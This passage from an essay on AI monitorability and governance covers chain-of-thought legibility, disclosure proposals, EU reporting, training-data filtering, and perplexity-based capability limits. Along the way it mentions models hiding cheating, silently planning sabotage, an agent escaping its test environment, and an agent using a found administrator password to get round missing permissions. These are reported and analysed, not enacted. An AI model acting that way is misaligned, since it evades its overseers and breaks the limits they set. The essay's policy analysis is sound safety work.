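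The proposer thought it would be easier to persuade a company to drop an architecture once there was evidence that it did harm. That may be true of a company that can afford to repeat a training run, but the critic seems right that most would look for a cheaper fix.

A ban on certain architectures has a different weakness, because companies could obey it and still lose monitorability through the better pre-training that Pachocki and colleagues studied. The critic suggested promising both a limit on architecture and a test of results. The limit would be clear before training starts, and the test would catch losses from other causes.

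An agreement between competitors not to use a more efficient architecture could break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement on architectures would also limit technical development, although for a very different reason. In the US, a safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe work.

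Companies could reduce this risk by announcing their limits separately or by working through an open standards body. A legal requirement would be safer still, since companies that obey the same law haven't conspired. Pachocki's proposal for mandatory standards therefore has this advantage over a pact between companies, as well as being easier to enforce.

### Letting rivals see what a company is doing

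If developers can't easily agree on a limit, they can still make it easier to see who is holding back. In the game, this shortens T and prevents false alarms.

A week after the Astra reports, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to publish the approximate opaque serial depth of their most capable models. The proposal covers any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that only the company's own researchers use. Rivals could then learn about a new architecture before it reached the market, and a company could abandon it before spending much on it.

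Outsiders would check the figures without needing to see the architecture. They could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. A company could also publish its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 had roughly this form, but no outsider had verified it.

Redwood Research also wants companies to let outside experts run their own experiments on monitorability, perhaps every six months. Each company would publish a policy that says which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Ideally, it would also reveal roughly how much of its research budget goes into risky architectures.

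The proposal concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to public disclosure of technical methods in general, because it helps other developers catch up. His objection applies more strongly to publishing a design than to publishing its depth, although competitors might infer even from a sudden rise in depth that loops work.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. They started with 21 possible measures and chose five areas, based on how informative each was, how easily companies could report it, and how easily outsiders could check it.

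| What a company should disclose | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for outside experts to raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How easily people can read the reasoning | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Whether the reasoning matches what the model computed | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | Partial | Partial | Partial |
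| How much reading the reasoning helps, compared with watching only actions | Full | Full | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that companies could report on all five, because at least one company has reported something on each. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since none of the three fully discloses the first four. The full disclosures are also hard to compare, because the companies use different tasks and measures.

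If OpenAI and Anthropic test the same property in different ways, neither can tell from the scores whether the other has held back, which limits how much the reports can reassure a rival. A common test would solve that problem, but companies might then train their models to do well on it. To reduce this risk, Davies and Bearman specify what companies should report and let each company choose its own tests, though they want shared scenarios for some measures. A better compromise may be for an outside body to run the same tests on every company's models and keep some of the questions secret.

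Companies already allow some outside access, though none of the examples here gives evaluators a standing right of inspection. Several companies shared internal models and their raw reasoning with METR for a trial assessment. Google DeepMind says it may provide raw reasoning when an assessment needs it. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural details with evaluators if those details were highly relevant to a risk, but warns that they could easily leak.

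Government testers can supply evidence that doesn't come from the developer or a competitor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 2 December 2026, draws on tests of models before their release. But AISI didn't complete its tests of how well monitors could catch Astra when it worked as an agent, so this evidence was missing for the model under dispute.

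Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, doubts that outsiders are ready to verify much. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that somebody could confirm or refute. An auditor can check a number such as depth more easily than a statement that a model remains "sufficiently monitorable". She would start by making the underlying evidence public, which fits Redwood's proposal better than a certificate would.

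Disclosure also works only if it has consequences. OpenAI disclosed Astra's loss of monitorability, faced heavy criticism, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough. In the game, seeing a breach preserves restraint only because the rival punishes it. Punishing a company for a less readable model by building another one would hurt everyone else too.

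### The EU's reporting duty

A regulator could respond without starting a race. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter file a Model Report with the European Commission's AI Office. According to Constantin, this creates an official recipient for the reporting that the 2025 position paper asked for. Meta refused to sign the code, but OpenAI signed all of it and so has a duty to report on its models.

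The report has to include five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can show the AI Office what a test looked like, but they would probably miss a rare problem. If a model hid its cheating in 1% of cases, five examples would include one of those cases only about 5% of the time. The full report goes to the regulator rather than to competitors, which protects trade secrets but does little to reassure a rival deciding whether to hold back.

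Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act still binds companies that don't sign. Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Hungary has proposed also placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

Martino Lena objects that companies still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She wants these decisions listed publicly, so that companies have to disclose them as choices. Such a list would be useful for monitorability, because two companies could report the same loss of monitorability and draw opposite conclusions about whether to release a model.

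In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argue for preserving readable reasoning through commitments by developers or possibly through regulation. Under their proposal, a company that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model hadn't become harder to monitor. The AI Office could then ask for changes without first proving that a new architecture was dangerous, but it would still have to decide how much loss of monitorability is too much.

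## Whether the privacy record carries over to dangerous capabilities

Hardly any company has given up a powerful AI design so that its systems could still be monitored, so regulators have few precedents for deciding how much loss of monitorability is too much. Most of the evidence about companies limiting their own capabilities comes from how they handle personal data. Companies have deleted face templates, moved location histories onto phones and waited years for a private way to offer group chats. It is unclear how far this experience applies to planning that an AI system doesn't write out, or to knowledge that would help somebody make a weapon.

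### What the two problems share

For both privacy and dangerous capabilities, somebody has to be able to reconstruct what happened, so the record has to exist before anyone knows it will matter. A company can't reliably delete a guess about a user's illness unless it recorded where the guess came from. It will also struggle to correct an agent that sent a false tip to the police unless it kept the agent's reasoning.

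Safety investigators would rather keep all of that record for years, though, while privacy engineers want to keep as little of it as possible. Signal protected its users from a grand jury by having almost nothing to hand over. An agent's transcripts may contain its users' emails and medical questions, so a company that keeps them all for safety builds the kind of archive that privacy law discourages. It could keep transcripts of its own tests for a long time and customers' transcripts only briefly, but the worst incident may happen in a customer's account.

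The argument about timing carries over better. Separate modules, saved copies of a model and summaries made in small pieces all make deletion easier, but developers have to adopt them early. Experiments on dangerous knowledge show the same pattern.

Engineers can also write both kinds of restraint as design rules, such as "keep location histories on the phone" or "allow no more than 20,000 steps between readable points". Somebody can check a design against these rules before the product exists, which is much harder with a rule about results, such as "cause no serious harm". But a design rule is useful only if the design is closely connected to the harm, and that connection is often weaker in AI safety than in privacy.

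### Where the comparison breaks down

In privacy cases, companies often give up a capability whose use is itself harmful. If an employer's software guesses a woman's mood against her wishes, the guess wrongs her whatever the employer does next. Microsoft directly prevented some of that harm when it removed emotion recognition from its Face service.

Unreadable reasoning doesn't hurt anyone by itself. It matters because it may hide a plan that would. The value of keeping a system's reasoning readable is therefore roughly

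q × (r − u) × D,

where q is the chance that the system attempts something harmful, r and u are the chances that a monitor stops the attempt with readable and unreadable reasoning, and D is the damage.

Suppose one system in a thousand would attempt sabotage, and a monitor would stop 80% of attempts if it could read the reasoning and 50% if it couldn't. For an agent that runs a bank's payments and could do $1 billion of damage, readable reasoning is worth 0.001 × 0.3 × $1 billion, or $300,000. For an agent that books restaurants and could do $1,000 of damage, it is worth 30 cents. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the gap between the two results is a good reason to base rules on readable reasoning on what an agent can do.

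A legibility test can also pick out the wrong systems. A harmless chess program could fail because it examines millions of positions without writing a word. A chatbot that explains in plain English how to grow a dangerous virus would pass any such test. Regulators can avoid the first mistake by limiting the rule to powerful general-purpose models, as Redwood Research did in its disclosure proposal. To avoid the second, they need a separate rule about the model's knowledge or behavior.

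Personal data and dangerous capabilities also differ in how easily a company can reverse its decision. Meta deleted its face templates, later returned to face matching, and could delete its face data again. A company that publishes a dangerous model's weights can't recall the copies. Leaked personal data can't be recalled either, so the difference is one of degree, but one copy of a dangerous model could harm people who had no dealings with the company. This makes the case for restraint before release stronger for dangerous capabilities than for most personal data.

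### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

The closest parallel to data minimisation is to keep dangerous material out of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They evaluated the models on the biology questions from WMDP, which cover knowledge related to biological weapons but are fairly harmless themselves.

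To build the filter, they had a language model draw up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their software flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second, smaller model to check flagged documents in the final stage and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

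When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer separately, they did about as well as guessing. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities, but their test of harmless biology left out virology because it overlapped too much with the weapons questions. The test therefore gives little evidence of what virologists would lose, and they are among the people most likely to miss the deleted material.

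The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the added safeguards but didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. The experiment is stronger evidence for acting early than anything in the privacy record, because it compares early and late methods on the same target.

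The attack took only 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could train for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the missing knowledge. The filtered models did well on a test that paired each question with a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal numbers when the subject comes up, blocked this attack, but no defence held when the attack was combined with further training. An agent that can search the web may therefore find what its developer removed. The added danger may be small, because a person with the same search tool could find the passage too.

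A company that runs the model on its own servers can turn this weakness into an advantage. It could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to biologists it has vetted. It could then record who used the material and withdraw access later, which it couldn't do if the knowledge were in the weights. An assistant that keeps its memories as text has the same advantage. The reserved weights that Shilov and colleagues tested later in 2025 could also limit access, since a developer could make one copy of the model with the biology and one without, but they tested this only on a very small model.

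Filtering seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without precise knowledge. If so, a developer could filter out instructions for growing a virus, but probably couldn't prevent deception this way.

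O'Brien and colleagues reported in August 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from pre-training, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Outsiders therefore had to take the filtering largely on trust.

### Models that keep learning after release

Leading developers generally keep a model's weights fixed between releases. A model that kept learning from its users could pick up a company's procedures or correct a repeated mistake without waiting for the next version. An important benefit of giving this up is that people use the same model that auditors tested.

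If each update has a 1% chance of breaking a property that an audit confirmed, the chance that the property still holds after 100 daily updates is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The developer could rerun its tests after every update, but a thorough audit may take weeks, so most versions would get only a shorter test.

Even a single update can go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too much. The company's usual tests had looked good. If the model had changed every day, OpenAI would have had more trouble working out which update caused the problem and which version to restore.

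Frequent updates can bring a substantial benefit for a narrow task. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported on a code-completion model that it retrained several times a day on users' reactions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. These figures don't measure how much Cursor would lose by updating less often, since it could collect the same reactions for a month and test one new version properly.

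Regulators have found a compromise for systems that learn. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system can keep learning without a new assessment if the provider described the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar scheme for medical devices. Both schemes are easier to apply to software that measures tumours than to a general assistant, whose developer can't list everything it might learn.

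The privacy record carries over well for fixed weights. If the weights don't change after an audit, the audit stays current and users' later remarks stay out of the weights, where deletion is hardest. The developer can instead store what the assistant learns about a user in text files, as Anthropic does, and both the user and an auditor can read them. But an audit of the weights alone would miss a dangerous instruction in one of those files.

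### Agents that exchange internal states

A company that runs many agents together could let them pass each other internal numbers instead of written messages. Suppose ten copies of the 60-layer model from the earlier table work on a problem in turn. If each writes a message to the next, the longest unreadable stretch is a single pass, or 4,920 steps. If each hands over its internal state, the stretch runs through all ten copies, or 49,200 steps. A limit on each model separately would not cover this longer stretch.

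In small experiments in 2025, a team led by Tianyu Fu of Tsinghua University connected pairs of models so that one could use the other's keys and values directly. These pairs were a few per cent more accurate than pairs that exchanged text, and about twice as fast. The method needed an extra network trained to translate between the two models.

Commercial agents mostly exchange text or structured data. Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, two common standards for connecting agents and tools, both work this way. Companies give up little by keeping to these formats when their agents work together, because one company's agent can't interpret another company's internal numbers. A company gives up more by keeping to them among its own agents, since those may all run on the same model and could save time on every message by exchanging internal numbers directly.

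The nearest precedent is Google's move from unnamed cohorts to readable topics, which was also mainly about legibility. Google could replace the cohorts with a list of a few hundred interests because advertisers could manage with broad categories. Agents working on a difficult program have much more to tell each other, so they probably lose more by using only words. An agent can also leave something out of a written message, but an investigator can at least compare the message with what the agent did.

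### A model that fails a task before it breaks a rule

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

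For example, an agent that can't finish a repair because it lacks permission to change a database might find an administrator's password in an old file. Under the draft code, the agent has to stop, even if the change would have been harmless and pleased its user.

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, six of them by breaking a rule. If it obeys the code, it completes 74. A customer who compares success rates sees the lower score but may never learn about the violations, so a company that follows the code could lose business to one that doesn't. This disadvantage would shrink if companies counted tasks completed by breaking a rule as failures.

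This restraint makes an agent easier to audit without limiting how it reasons. An auditor who finds that the agent used the password can conclude that it broke the rule without knowing its motive. But the log has to record which permissions the agent had, and the agent has to recognise that a rule applies. Training can also work against the code, because rewarding only completed tasks teaches the model to find a way round obstacles. The developer would need to include tasks where the right result is to stop.

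A model that followed Microsoft's draft code would still be capable of everything the code forbids. Meta was in a similar position when it deleted its face templates but kept the software that made them. Microsoft can enforce the code on a model it runs itself, but anyone who had the weights could train the model to stop following it. The draft hadn't influenced any training when Microsoft published it, and a revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027. There is therefore no evidence yet on how often a model would obey the code or how much work would go unfinished as a result.

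### When readable reasoning requires a less capable model

In all four cases, a developer gives up something specific and can keep improving the model in other ways. But if better text prediction by itself makes models rely less on readable reasoning, as draganover argues and Pachocki and colleagues found at OpenAI, developers may have to limit a model's overall capability to keep its reasoning readable.

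The privacy record has no real equivalent of a company having to make its product worse at everything. Google Maps could still give directions after Google moved location histories to phones, and Signal eventually found private ways to provide the features it had delayed.

Readable reasoning remains useful as long as dangerous plans are too long for a model to make silently, so the conflict is only partial. Suppose a serious act of sabotage takes about eight hours of human-level planning, and the best model can do 30 minutes' worth without writing anything down. If that limit doubles with each generation, it reaches eight hours after four generations. Until then, a developer could allow some improvement and still expect to see part of the plan. But the model could already silently plan sabotage that takes only 20 minutes of planning, and nobody has a reliable list of how much planning each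 kind of harm takes.

Beyond that point, the developer has to either monitor the model another way, such as by reading its internal numbers, or hold capability back. Its reason for holding back may still be legibility, but users would get a weaker model and a rival would see an opportunity to overtake the developer. Holding back therefore needs a much stronger justification than giving up a few loops.

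### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's leaders proposed a restraint of this kind in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the actual tokens in a text of N tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

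log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as picking at random among four tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He also published OpenAI's figures, though they would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress.

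*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses those figures, which cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If better text prediction makes models' reasoning less readable, the pressure on monitoring is growing quickly.

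Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a broader version of the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Losing that ability would then be a reason to limit capability in general.

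Altman and Brockman want the same rules to apply across companies so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and says this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. But the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a first draft, but it fairly describes how little the proposal would currently stop a company from doing.

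### Kaplan's reply and what a limit would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it, including that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concerns that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

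Models can become much more capable with little change in loss. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made until late 2025.

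In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit might slow progress. He used the scores of 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models with published weights improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

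On these figures, a perplexity limit might roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov questions how well the estimate applies to the leading companies' unpublished models. A limit would also change what those companies worked on. If they moved researchers and computing power from pre-training to reinforcement learning, progress at a fixed perplexity could be faster than it was in his data.

That shift could also weaken the monitoring that the limit is meant to protect, because reinforcement learning can give a model more control over its written reasoning. A company might keep its model from getting better at silent reasoning but make it better at controlling what it writes. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much reinforcement learning the company adds, which nobody has measured under a limit.

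Companies could also game a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but might find it harder to judge a company that had changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at once.

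If somebody relaxed or broke the rule, companies could also cause a sudden jump in capabilities by using all the better training methods they had found while they waited. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pre-training methods as well. They still favour the proposal as it stands, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and the companies could improve a weak standard later. They think other ways of slowing progress would work better, and warn that today's base models may already be good enough that further post-training could produce a superhuman AI researcher.

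Both companies have now published figures they would normally have kept secret, which makes it easier for each to see what the other is doing. The figures are still hard to compare because differences in tokens and test data affect the scores. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies. Someone would also have to decide when a company had crossed a limit, and Pachocki didn't say who should.
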